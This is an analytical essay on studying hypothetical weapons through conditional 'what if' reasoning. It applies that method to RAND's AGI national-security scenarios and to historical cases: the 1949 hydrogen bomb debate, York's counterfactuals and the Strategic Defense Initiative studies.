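# Studying the military consequences of a superintelligence that may never exist: the "what if" method

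## What a "what if" study of a weapon claims

A what-if study supposes that a technology exists and works out what would follow, without claiming that it ever will exist. Governments, officers and scientists have studied weapons this way for decades. They asked what a hydrogen bomb would do to world politics before anyone knew how to make one, and later asked similar questions about missile defences in space, molecular machines and code-breaking quantum computers. The latest subject is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or surpasses human beings. In 2025 RAND, a nonprofit American research institution, described a computer with human or superhuman intelligence as "for now, a what-if". RAND vice president Jim Mitre and senior engineer Joel Predd had set out five national security problems that such a machine would raise. They did not guess whether or when it would come, and predicted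 only that if it did, the consequences would be so profound that the US government needs to take steps now.

That prediction is conditional, but officials would have to take the steps now, whether or not the machine ever comes. RAND also urged American leaders to anticipate the day "when" the what-if becomes "What now?", which, read literally, is a forecast. It is easy to confuse a conditional claim with a forecast, so it helps to separate them.

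### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains of interest.

Definitions of AGI and superintelligence vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the bar for AGI at the most competent humans, and suggests that superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Mitre and Predd, counts both human-level and superhuman-level cognition as AGI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", according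 to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. President Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

A military study risks assuming AGI at the start and relying on superintelligence later, which changes the question without answering the original one. An AGI that does the work of a good staff officer might make a headquarters faster and cheaper to run, but finding every enemy submarine in the ocean is much harder.

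### Antecedent, link, consequent, policy step

A what-if study has four parts. The antecedent, or "if", is the supposed technology and the conditions under which it arrives. The consequent is the military or political result. The link is the reasoning that leads from the antecedent to the consequent. The policy step is the move from "if this, then that" to "so we should do this now".

Mitre (2025) gives a short example in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. He asked what the government would do if, in the next few years, a leading AI company announced a model equivalent to one million computer programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. He said AGI might find and exploit the weaknesses in an enemy's cyber defences so well that its owner could carry out "a splendid first cyber strike". In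 nuclear strategy, a splendid first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before the enemy can fire them.

The condition in a "what if" study is not met if nobody builds the model, or if somebody builds it in circumstances other than those the study assumes. Mitre's example assumes that the ability arrives suddenly and that one side gets it first. The example would not apply if two rivals reached the same ability within weeks of each other, or approached it by small steps that everyone could watch.

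If only one country has the model, its million programmers can attack networks, but they can also repair them. The model may therefore not give an attacker the advantage. That depends on how many enemy systems a hacker can reach, how quickly the defender finds and fixes vulnerabilities, and whether the attacker can rehearse without revealing the plan. Mitre was careful to tell the senators only that such a model could disrupt the balance between offence and defence in cyberspace, without saying which side would benefit.

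Even if an analyst is right about everything the model can do to a network, and the attack goes exactly to plan, the consequent can be wrong about what the attack achieves in a war. A strike is splendid only if the victim cannot retaliate. A country whose networks have collapsed may still have submarines at sea carrying nuclear missiles, and its leaders may see the collapse as a reason to use them.

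For the policy step, Mitre described two opposite programmes that start from the same premise. Some people want a crash effort to build AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project that produced the atomic bomb; a US congressional commission recommended one in 2024. Others want a moratorium until developers are certain they can control the technology. Mitre worried that a crash effort might spur China to race, and that under a moratorium China might race anyway and get ahead. Neither worry follows from the original conditional. Choosing between the programmes requires further premises about how Beijing would react and which danger is worse, and a study can get these wrong even if it gets the first three parts right.

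Mitre's own, more modest advice was that officials should understand the current state of the technology, operators should experiment with it, and agencies should have plans ready for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese lead. Most of that would be useful even with AI well short of AGI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, look for measures that would avert disaster whatever course AGI takes. A Manhattan Project for AGI, by contrast, would lose most of its value if AGI proved unattainable.

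Mitre said that technologists who sound the alarm are "a little out of their depth" on national security, while many people in national security don't know the current technology well. The people best able to judge the antecedent are therefore often poor judges of whether the consequences would follow from it, and vice versa.

### The probability of the "then" and the probability of the "if"

Someone who says "if A, then very probably C" has given a conditional probability, the probability of C on the supposition that A is true. The plain probability of C is a different number. The two are connected by a standard formula:

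P(C) = P(C given A) × P(A) + P(C given not-A) × P(not-A)

The cyber strike can serve as an example again, with invented figures. Let A be the arrival of the million-programmer model in one country's hands within some period, and let C be a successful disarming strike in that period. Suppose analysts put the probability of A at 10%, and the probability of C if A happens at 90%. The probability of both is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the route through the new model adds only 9 percentage points to the probability of the strike. If the chance of such a strike without the model is 2%, that adds another 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, or 1.8 points, for a total of 10.8%.

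The result is sensitive to the probability of the antecedent. If that probability rises from 10% to 50%, the new model's contribution rises from 9 points to 45, and if it falls to 1%, the contribution is less than one point. Long chains of reasoning also reduce the contribution more than they seem to. If the link consists of four steps, each 90% likely provided the earlier ones hold, the whole link is about 66% likely, and the contribution falls from 9 points to 6.6.

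The study still has value. A 9% chance of a disarming strike would be alarming, and whether it justifies a given precaution depends on the precaution's downsides and how much harm it would prevent. But a reader who remembers the danger as 90% has overestimated it tenfold. It is also a mistake to dismiss the study because the antecedent is unlikely, since the analysts may never have claimed that it was likely.

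Real surveys contain both kinds of number. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, who estimated a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half of the participants also thought that, once AI did so on most tasks, there was at least an even chance of technological progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years. Someone could easily report the second answer as "experts give even odds to a tenfold acceleration". Combining an even chance of arrival by 2047 with an even chance of acceleration afterwards gives about one in four. (This is rough, because typical answers to two separate questions do not strictly multiply.)

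Analysts can also accept the same antecedent and disagree about what would follow from it. Some fear that superintelligence could locate and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could thwart these approaches and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues add a point that I think is too easily overlooked in such disputes: even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make governments quick to fire in a crisis. That is a separate conditional whose antecedent is a belief, and it could come true even if nobody ever builds superintelligence.

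### Forecasts and counterfactuals

A forecast is a claim that something will happen, usually by a given date, so anyone can check it once that date has passed. In April 2024, for example, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027 (Marcus, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*). Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, reasonably treats the later claim as the earlier one with the date pushed back, though the wording differs a little.

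RAND gave no date, so the technology's late arrival would not refute its conditional. This protects the analyst from embarrassment, but if the technology never arrives, nobody finds out whether the link between it and its consequences was sound. Scenarios, which describe a possible course of events, can be forecasts or conditionals. *AI 2027* calls its scenario a "best guess", which makes it a forecast of sorts. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios, including at least one in which AI capabilities level off, to help governments decide under deep uncertainty.

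Like a counterfactual about the past, a "what if" study of superintelligence supposes something and works out the consequences. But a historian who asks what would have happened if Germany had built an atomic bomb by 1944 knows that it did not, and can reason from the record of the actual war, including its factories, aircraft and commanders' orders. Someone studying superintelligence does not know whether the supposition will turn out true and has no record of a war fought with it, so they have to rely on analogy, theory and games. It is too late to advise the governments of 1944, but a study of superintelligence may still guide action.

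### Two senses of "critical"

Studying a scenario critically can mean testing its assumptions, as with the cyber strike above, or asking whose interests the scenario serves.

Hanna and Bender (2025) do the latter in *The Myth of AGI*. They argue that AGI has no precise meaning, that its definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it, and that talk of its inevitability helps technology executives escape accountability while they collect private capital and public money. They open with a January 2025 press conference for the launch of Stargate, an investment in AI infrastructure, where the head of the investment firm SoftBank said AGI was coming "very, very soon".

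This sort of criticism cannot show that a link is false. If a million artificial programmers could disarm a country, they could do so even if the company that gave the warning also sold the programmers. Companies are not the only interested parties either, since an armed service can gain funding from a new threat. Hanna and Bender's argument does apply to the antecedent. When asked how AI would develop over the next five years, Mitre said that he did not know, and passed on what RAND hears from technologists at the forefront of the field. Many of those technologists have a financial stake in the answer, which is a good reason to look for evidence from people who do not.

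### How open the "if" is at the end of 2026

Some scholars think the condition in a "what if" study of AGI has already been met. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued that, by reasonable standards, current language models already constitute AGI. In the university's account of the comment, Johnson describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the middle requires gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several domains, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and his colleagues think current models meet the lower two, and they see no reason to demand the highest, which few humans reach. Their case depends on judging minds by what they produce. A critic can reject the comparison because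 engineers designed the models and know the basic principle on which they work, which is not true of the human mind.

Executives made similar claims in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Their statements are therefore weaker evidence than the *Nature* comment, which at least sets out standards that a reader can dispute.

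The 2023 survey put the even-odds date decades away, at 2047, though Rendall and colleagues add that estimates have fallen quickly since and that many people now expect AGI within a decade. Hanna and Bender give no probability, but they say the term does not refer to any particular imminent technology. A defence planner who agreed with them would put the probability of the antecedent close to zero over the usual span of defence plans.

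Chen himself insists that superintelligence is a separate question, and that too was disputed in the autumn of 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century problem. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the community around Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, declared "full confidence" in the proof. Musk wrote that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that his post named no model and gave no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that AI still could not drive a car unaided in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do with about 20 hours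 of practice.

By the definition above, LeCun has the stronger argument, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is extraordinary evidence of mathematical ability, but superintelligence requires a large lead over humans in virtually every domain. Outlook India still described ASI as hypothetical that month, though that does not make it remote. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that superintelligence "is arriving", and that the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner said in October that it could be a year to 18 months away.

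Some politicians moved directly from Wang's warning to policy proposals, including Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who called the same day for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Governments that prefer to wait until superintelligence exists may not be able to tell when it does. Mitre and Predd describe the threshold to AGI as unknown and "potentially unknowable", and there is no agreed threshold for superintelligence either.

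## The hydrogen bomb debate of 1949

The General Advisory Committee (1949) had to judge the hydrogen bomb although nobody knew how to build one. Nobody at the time expected trouble recognising a working bomb, since the first would make the largest explosion people had ever set off. The committee was a panel of scientists and engineers who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. Its chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had led the design of the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos.

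The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August, and some American physicists and politicians wanted to respond with a far more powerful weapon they called the super. An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei (fission), while the super would also join light ones (fusion). Physicists had worked on the theory for seven years with no practical result. The AEC asked the committee "whether the nation would use such a weapon if it could be built", and what it would be worth compared with atomic bombs. The members answered these what-if questions in two days.

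### The committee's reasoning

Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October 1949 (the chemist Glenn Seaborg was in Europe). They gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but declined to put a probability on any particular design. They also warned that only building and exploding a device, not theory, would show whether it worked, and that it might take many tests to find a working model or to establish that there was none.

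Some of Oppenheimer's critics later suggested that the committee had understated the technical prospects to support a moral objection. The physicist Herbert York replied in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that, given what anyone knew at the time, the estimate could hardly have been more positive. York's argument is the stronger one, although the six members who signed the majority annex sounded less optimistic there, writing that it was "by no means certain that the weapon can be developed at all". The two statements are compatible, since a 60% chance is far from certain, but someone who read only the annex would probably infer a lower figure.

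The majority expected the super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs and to devastate 20 to 100 times the area. The second range is smaller because the radius of blast damage grows only with the cube root of the energy, so the area grows with its two-thirds power:

100^(2/3) ≈ 22 and 1,000^(2/3) = 100

By this measure, which leaves out radioactivity, 20 to 100 ordinary atomic bombs could do as much damage as one super. That helps explain why the committee could not tell whether the super would be cheaper per unit of damage, and why its members thought a large stock of atomic bombs might serve instead.

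The committee reasoned about military use from the size of the explosion. A bomb that destroyed hundreds of square miles would kill enormous numbers of civilians whatever its target, so using it would take the policy of "exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. The committee recognized that a working super could also be made smaller, but thought there was no chance that smaller versions would be an economical alternative to atomic bombs.

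The majority doubted that an American programme would deter Moscow from building a super. If the Soviets built one and used it, the majority argued, American atomic bombs could retaliate about as effectively as an American super could. This argument does not require any Soviet restraint. The majority also hoped that the United States could limit "the totality of war" by setting an example, which was a much weaker part of its case. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, could not understand why Moscow would follow the example. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reviewed the episode in The New York Review of Books in 1982 and found that neither Oppenheimer nor his fellow member James Conant ever gave solid reasons for the hope.

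All eight members advised against an all-out effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop the weapon and wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced". The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a minority annex that called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other nations to join a solemn pledge not to build it. If a country broke the pledge by testing a bomb, they thought it highly probable that the United States could detect the test from outside that country. In its main report, the General Advisory Committee said that some members wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet response. Fermi and Rabi did not include that condition in their annex.

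None of the eight proposed that the United States give up its nuclear weapons. In the same report they called for more fissile material, more atomic weapons for battlefield use and continued work on "boosting", which uses a small fusion reaction to make an atomic bomb more efficient. Rabi recalled in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954) that they had not wanted to jeopardise a good fission programme for an object "that we didn't understand".

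### The case for going ahead

The super's best-known advocate was the physicist Edward Teller, who had promoted it for years. Ernest Lawrence, another leading physicist, also supported it, as did Senator Brien McMahon and Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners. In York's summary, they believed the Soviets were bound to build it eventually, so renouncing it would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. They also saw no moral difference between developing the super and any other weapon.

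Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, set out his premises in a numbered list. He put the chance of success at better than 50-50, about the same as the committee's estimate, but he disagreed with the committee about the Soviet Union. He thought that the weapon might take only about two years to perfect, that the Soviets might have started years earlier, and that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give it up on moral grounds. He added that a super could be used not only against cities but also against an army in the field, or to stop a landing on American shores.

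The commissioners were split over whether to develop the bomb, though they agreed on eleven technical premises in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), a memorandum that reached Truman on 9 November. They agreed, for example, that the project had a better than even chance of success, that it would probably take at least three years, and that the Soviet Union could do it in about the same time. They also agreed that supers might add little to America's power to retaliate by 1956, compared with making more atomic bombs. Three of them advised against development. The other two, Strauss and Gordon Dean, advised approaching Moscow secretly about arms control and going ahead if that failed.

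Part of the disagreement was about which decision would be easier to reverse. Henry Smyth, who voted against, argued that the president could reverse a decision to hold back more easily than one to go ahead at full speed. Strauss replied that if the United States publicly renounced the weapon and then changed its mind during a crisis, Moscow might take the change as a sign of hostile intent. Both arguments are plausible, and neither depends on how the bomb would work.

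At least one of the shared premises was revised before the month ended. The commissioners had told Truman that perhaps ten supers might dangerously pollute the earth's atmosphere, but on 25 November Strauss reported that newer studies put the number at many hundreds.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed services, told the Secretary of Defense on 23 November that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to. They did not explain what the Soviets could do with it that American atomic bombs would not deter. They were more careful about feasibility. They listed the military advantages that would follow "if" the weapon proved feasible, and called for finding out whether it was. But if the advisory committee was right that only a test explosion could settle the question, finding out meant building the bomb. Acheson likewise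 expected that a demonstration of feasibility would lead promptly to the manufacture of weapons.

### Truman decides

Truman asked Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, to advise him. The three met as a group only twice. By 19 January 1950 the president had decided that the Joint Chiefs' paper "made good sense". The meeting at which the three recommended proceeding lasted seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson, Truman asked "Can the Russians do it?", everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. He announced the decision on 31 January and ordered an all-out effort in March.

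Nobody at that meeting knew whether anyone could build the weapon. Those who nodded meant that the Soviets could build it if it was possible at all. That belief was reasonable, and it was enough for Truman because he had accepted the Joint Chiefs' premise that a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable. The committee had argued mainly against that premise, and he does not seem to have examined it.

Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the options he was given, but that he was given too few. In The New York Review of Books, he reconstructs another option from the Fermi-Rabi annex: the United States could have proposed that neither country test a thermonuclear (fusion) device. Neither side could be sure of having the weapon without a test, and each could detect a large test from abroad, so the agreement would not have required inspectors on Soviet soil. Theoretical work could have continued.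 But the United States had to make the offer before the first test, and no one suggested it to Truman. Bundy concedes that Stalin might well have refused.

The United States would also have lost very little from a test ban if the super had turned out to be impossible, whereas a crash programme would have been mostly wasted.

### The design fails and the bomb works

During 1950, calculations at Los Alamos indicated that the design the committee had considered would not work. The physicist Hans Bethe called this design "Method A" in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, an essay he wrote in 1954 (Bethe, 1989). Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different approach, and on 1 November 1952 the United States exploded a device called Mike in the Marshall Islands. It released the energy of 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons), roughly 1,000 times as much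 as the first atomic bombs. Mike was too heavy to be a practical weapon, but in March 1954 the Americans tested a 15-megaton device that they could readily adapt for delivery by aircraft.

The Mike test succeeded after three years, within the five the committee had allowed. None of the committee's members had foreseen the method that worked, but their forecast could still come true because they had estimated the chance of solving the problem by any method. A single success cannot show that their odds were right, since it could also have happened if the true chance had been 20%.

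Someone reviewing the question late in 1950 could easily have made the opposite mistake and concluded that the weapon was impossible and the debate had been academic, because the only design under consideration had failed. A few months later, that conclusion would have been wrong.

### York's alternative worlds

York, who had worked on the American superbomb himself, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the advice, first in his 1975 article and again in *The Advisors* (1976). He assumed that the United States renounced the super but kept improving its atomic bombs, and that the Soviets ignored the gesture and carried on.

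In reality, the Soviets tested a bomb of a few hundred kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) in August 1953. It drew part of its energy from fusion but could not be scaled up like Mike. By then the Americans had tested an all-fission bomb of 500 kilotons, which Bethe had proposed as a substitute for the super. In York's reconstruction, the 1953 Soviet test still takes place and sets off an American crash programme. If that programme had taken as long as the real one, the Americans would have tested their first super in April 1956. York thought they would probably have been somewhat quicker, because they would have had better computers, three more years of theory, data from the boosting tests and wider political support.

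| | First American multimegaton test | First Soviet multimegaton test |
|---|---|---|
| Actual world | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's "most probable" alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's "worst plausible" alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

The Soviet date is later in the middle row because York believed that Mike had helped the Soviets. They learned from it that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues about how to proceed. Even in the worst plausible case, the two countries reach the weapon within months of each other. York argued that a few months would have mattered little, because going from a prototype to a large number of weapons typically takes years and the United States had the greater capacity to produce them. He also saw a less likely but much better outcome, in which the delay lasted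 until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power and they agreed to limit the weapon. He put the chance of this well below even but thought it worth a small risk.

Strauss argued that if the United States had waited for the Soviet test, it might never have had time to catch up. Bundy calls this "almost surely nonsense" and accepts York's technical case, but he raises a political objection. He argues that any president who had renounced the weapon would have suffered the heaviest kind of political damage if the Soviets had then appeared to achieve a breakthrough. York's dates do not resolve this problem, because the public would have reacted to the Soviet explosion long before anyone could show that it had not upset the balance.

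In York's own account, Teller and Ulam had their idea during the final calculations for a 1951 test that the United States had added in response to the first Soviet atomic bomb. Without that test, they might have had the idea much later. York gives good reasons why a programme begun in 1953 would have moved quickly, but nobody could have known when the idea would come, so things could have gone worse than in his "worst plausible" world. It is also uncertain how much the fallout from Mike helped the Soviets, since Soviet scientists later said that they had bungled the analysis.

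If the Americans had built the hydrogen bomb several years after the Soviets, York's case would have rested on the committee's original argument that atomic bombs were enough to deter a country with hydrogen bombs. That argument is fairly strong, because by the mid-1950s the United States had thousands of atomic bombs against perhaps 200 Soviet ones, and Soviet leaders would have had to expect to lose their main cities whichever kind of bomb the Americans used.

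York had his own position on the arms race. In the preface to the book, which Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011) quotes, he wrote that American policies had driven the race faster than the country's security required, and he later worked for a comprehensive test ban under President Carter. His dates can still be checked. The more serious limitation is that Truman did not have those dates in January 1950 and could not rule out Strauss's suggestion that the Soviets were already well along. York gives good reasons to think that following the committee's advice would have been safe, but a president with only the committee's report could not have been nearly so sure.

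### What depended on the design

The majority wrote that the super was "in a totally different category from an atomic bomb". Mike proved them right, although it worked by a method they had not considered. They had put the weapon in its own category because, once someone solved the problem of ignition, adding more of a cheap fuel would make the explosion as large as anyone wanted. This is true of any design that ignites the fuel, so the conclusions the committee drew from it about the area of destruction and the number of civilian deaths applied equally to Mike.

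The claim that only a test could settle the matter also held up after the design was abandoned. Teller later said that without the 1951 test nobody would have had the confidence to go on. The claim about detection held up too, at least as far as it was put to use. The Americans knew at once that the Soviet explosion of August 1953 was partly thermonuclear.

The committee did much worse on economics. Its members wrote that there was "no chance" of smaller supers competing with atomic bombs, and Fermi and Rabi thought the weapon offered an advantage only at 100 or more times the energy of an atomic bomb. Later designs made smaller thermonuclear weapons practical, and most American strategic warheads today have yields below half a megaton. Such warheads can still destroy a city, but an attacker can also aim them at a missile silo or a naval base, which somewhat weakened the argument that the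 weapon had no use except mass killing. In 1982 Bundy wrote that some thermonuclear warheads were helpful to "a sober and moderate policy of deterrence". The committee had reason to be more cautious about cost, because in the same paragraph that ruled out economical small supers, its members said the design was too vague for them to estimate what any super would cost.

The worry about resources also proved mistaken. Rabi told Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954 that the fission and fusion programmes had turned out to be compatible, because Los Alamos had "worked miracles". On the other side, the Joint Chiefs had claimed that a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable, but this was never tested because the Soviets never had one.

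As written, the majority's advice did not depend on the bomb's design, because it said that a super bomb should never be produced. Oppenheimer's view was less fixed. Rabi remembered him saying during the 1949 discussion that he would be willing to sign either annex, or both. At the hearing, Oppenheimer testified that the committee's opposition could not have been unqualified and permanent. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, the government's lawyer then read him the majority's sentence about never producing the bomb, and he conceded that it opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. He also told the hearing that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue about its use afterwards. If the committee had known in late 1949 what it learned by early 1951, he said, he could not very well imagine that its report would have had the same tone.

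## The Strategic Defense Initiative

The hydrogen bomb worked less than three years after Truman's decision, but more than four decades after President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against ballistic missiles, nobody has built one that could stop a large attack. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) asked a television audience on 23 March: what if Americans no longer had to rely on the threat of retaliation, because "we could intercept and destroy strategic ballistic missiles" before they landed? He asked the country's scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", but did not say how. In 1984 the Defense Department set up a research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and planned to spend about $33 billion on it in its first six years.

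Until then the United States had deterred a Soviet attack mainly by threatening to retaliate. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 the two superpowers had agreed to give up almost all missile defences, which left each exposed to the other's retaliation. A shield could upset this arrangement even if its owner wanted only protection, because a country that can block retaliation can also attack without being punished. Reagan acknowledged this in the speech, saying that people could see defences paired with offensive weapons as "fostering an aggressive policy". People could therefore argue about the shield's effect on deterrence without knowing whether it would work. They also had a reason not to wait, since tests of the new weapons might break the treaty years before anything was ready to deploy.

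The administration asked a panel of about 50 scientists and engineers under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, to draw up a research plan. It asked a separate team of outside experts under Fred Hoffman to study strategy. Hoffman's team concluded that nobody could say when or whether the country would reach full protection, and paid more attention to partial defences that would make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed.

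### The physicists' study of 1987

The American Physical Society (APS), the professional body of American physicists, examined whether the antecedent, a working missile shield, was possible. Its members had disagreed about the shield since the speech, and it wanted to publish an unclassified account of the science. The study covered directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams), which many people expected to be crucial. In principle, these weapons could reach a missile during the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, before it releases its warheads and decoys.

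Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of AT&T Bell Laboratories led the group, which included scientists from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory and the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory. In *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis (1987) worked out how much energy a weapon would need to deliver to destroy a missile at long range, and compared this with what laboratories had achieved. They left out cost, arms control and strategic stability, and did not discuss software in detail.

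| Device | Achieved by 1987 | Required | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride chemical laser | over 200 kilowatts | at least 20 megawatts | at least 100 times |
| Excimer laser (a pulsed ultraviolet laser) | about 10 kilojoules per pulse | at least 100 megajoules | 10,000 times |
| Free-electron laser at a wavelength of 1 micrometre | about 1 megawatt peak power | 100,000 to 1 million megawatts | 100,000 to 1 million times |
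| Electron beam guided along a laser-made channel | 95 metres | over 1,000 kilometres | over 10,000 times |

The chemical laser had the smallest shortfall, but the physicists considered it one of the less attractive candidates, partly because of its long wavelength. A laser's spot on a distant target widens in proportion to the wavelength, so the hydrogen fluoride laser, at 2.8 micrometres, would spread its energy over about eight times the area (2.8² ≈ 7.8) that a 1-micrometre laser would cover with the same mirror. It would need a larger mirror to compensate, and large mirrors are hard to swing quickly from one missile to the next.

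Lasers on the ground could be bigger, but clouds would block them. The group estimated that five sites with independent weather would give a 99.7% chance that at least one had a clear sky. That implies each site would be under cloud about 31% of the time, since 0.31⁵ ≈ 0.003.

A laser had to meet several requirements at once, so one that gained power by losing beam quality would be no closer to working as a weapon. The Soviets could respond by building boosters that burned out faster, adding decoys or attacking the satellites. Bloembergen and colleagues thought these responses might be easier and cheaper than the weapons they were meant to defeat.

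Even so, the physicists left open whether the weapons were possible. They wrote that there was too little information to decide, and that even in the best circumstances an informed decision would take "a decade or more of intensive research". The headline of The Scientist's *APS* (1987) was much more hopeful, placing Star Wars, as the programme was popularly known, "a decade or more away". The physicists meant that it would take at least ten years to find out whether the weapons would be effective, and building them would take more time after that.

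Supporters of SDI disputed the estimate. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* conceded that the report was "basically good physics", but argued that the panel had not understood how fast the research was moving, and that the neutral particle beam had done much better than expected. Faster progress on one device would not have closed the other gaps, so this example does little to weaken the estimate. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos disputed ten technical points, and the group's two chairmen answered each one in Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel's *Debate on APS Directed Energy Weapons Study*. A more important limit of the study, which the group stated openly, was that it did not review interceptors that destroy a missile by hitting it. Its findings on directed energy weapons therefore could not rule out other methods, just as the failure of one hydrogen bomb design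 in 1950 could not rule out other designs.

A shield also had to work as a whole, and nobody could rehearse a full nuclear attack to find its faults beforehand. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) examined the technology, survivability and software of such a system. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Catastrophic Failure*, the office's analysts saw a very good chance of a "catastrophic failure" the first time the system was needed.

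### What would follow from a working shield

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, had already published a different kind of study, *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985). Part of it set feasibility and cost aside and addressed the question "Why would we want ballistic missile defense weapons if we could have them?" This part considered five levels of defence, from nothing new to a shield that would let the enemy destroy few or no targets, and mostly assumed that both superpowers had the same level.

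The analysts found that better missile defences do not always make countries safer. With no new defences, each country could still destroy the other after being attacked, so most people thought neither had much reason to strike first. Some disagreed, because the Defense Department estimated that one type of Soviet missile could destroy 80% of America's Minuteman missiles in their silos. With near-perfect defences, a first strike would accomplish almost nothing. The danger was greatest at what OTA called Level 2, where a country could protect most of its land-based missiles or most of its cities, but not both.

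Suppose, to use invented numbers, that two countries each have 1,000 warheads and a shield that can stop 300. If one country launches everything, 700 warheads get through. But if its rival attacks first and destroys 700 of the warheads on the ground, only 300 are left to retaliate with, and the rival's shield can stop them all. Without that shield, those 300 warheads would have done terrible damage, and the threat of them would probably have been enough to deter the attack. Both countries can work this out, so each has a reason to fire first. A shield designed by superintelligence would give them the same reason.

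On the other hand, OTA's analysts thought Level 2 ought to make generals cautious, because no planner could predict how an attack would go. But the possible gains from striking first would rise with the uncertainty, and so would the risks of waiting. The analysts also noted that, at any level of protection, if each country's shield was in orbit and only the other's shield could destroy it, whoever fired first might disarm the other.

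Even people who wanted the near-perfect shield had to take Level 2 seriously, because the superpowers might have to pass through it on the way and could stay there for years. A cooperative transition, with both countries cutting their missiles as their defences grew, would have been much safer, but OTA could not find anyone who could propose a plausible agreement to bring it about.

Without an agreement, the likely result was an arms race. Each country would suspect the other of preparing to strike first and would add missiles to make sure that enough got through. The Soviet Union was well equipped for this. By the Pentagon's count, it had produced 100 intercontinental and 200 submarine-launched missiles in 1984, while NATO had produced no intercontinental missiles and 80 submarine-launched ones. A Soviet general, Nikolai Chervov, had already told reporters that Moscow would respond with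 more offensive weapons as well as defensive measures.

Most of these conclusions depend on how the two governments would react and very little on lasers, because any interceptor that stopped the same number of warheads would create the same incentives. Elsewhere in the report, OTA did assess feasibility. It judged that the United States could protect a useful share of its missile silos with technology "reasonably well in hand", but could not guarantee the survival of its population if the Soviets were determined to prevent it. The nearly perfect shield was therefore the least likely, and a partial one, with its mixed effects, was more realistic.

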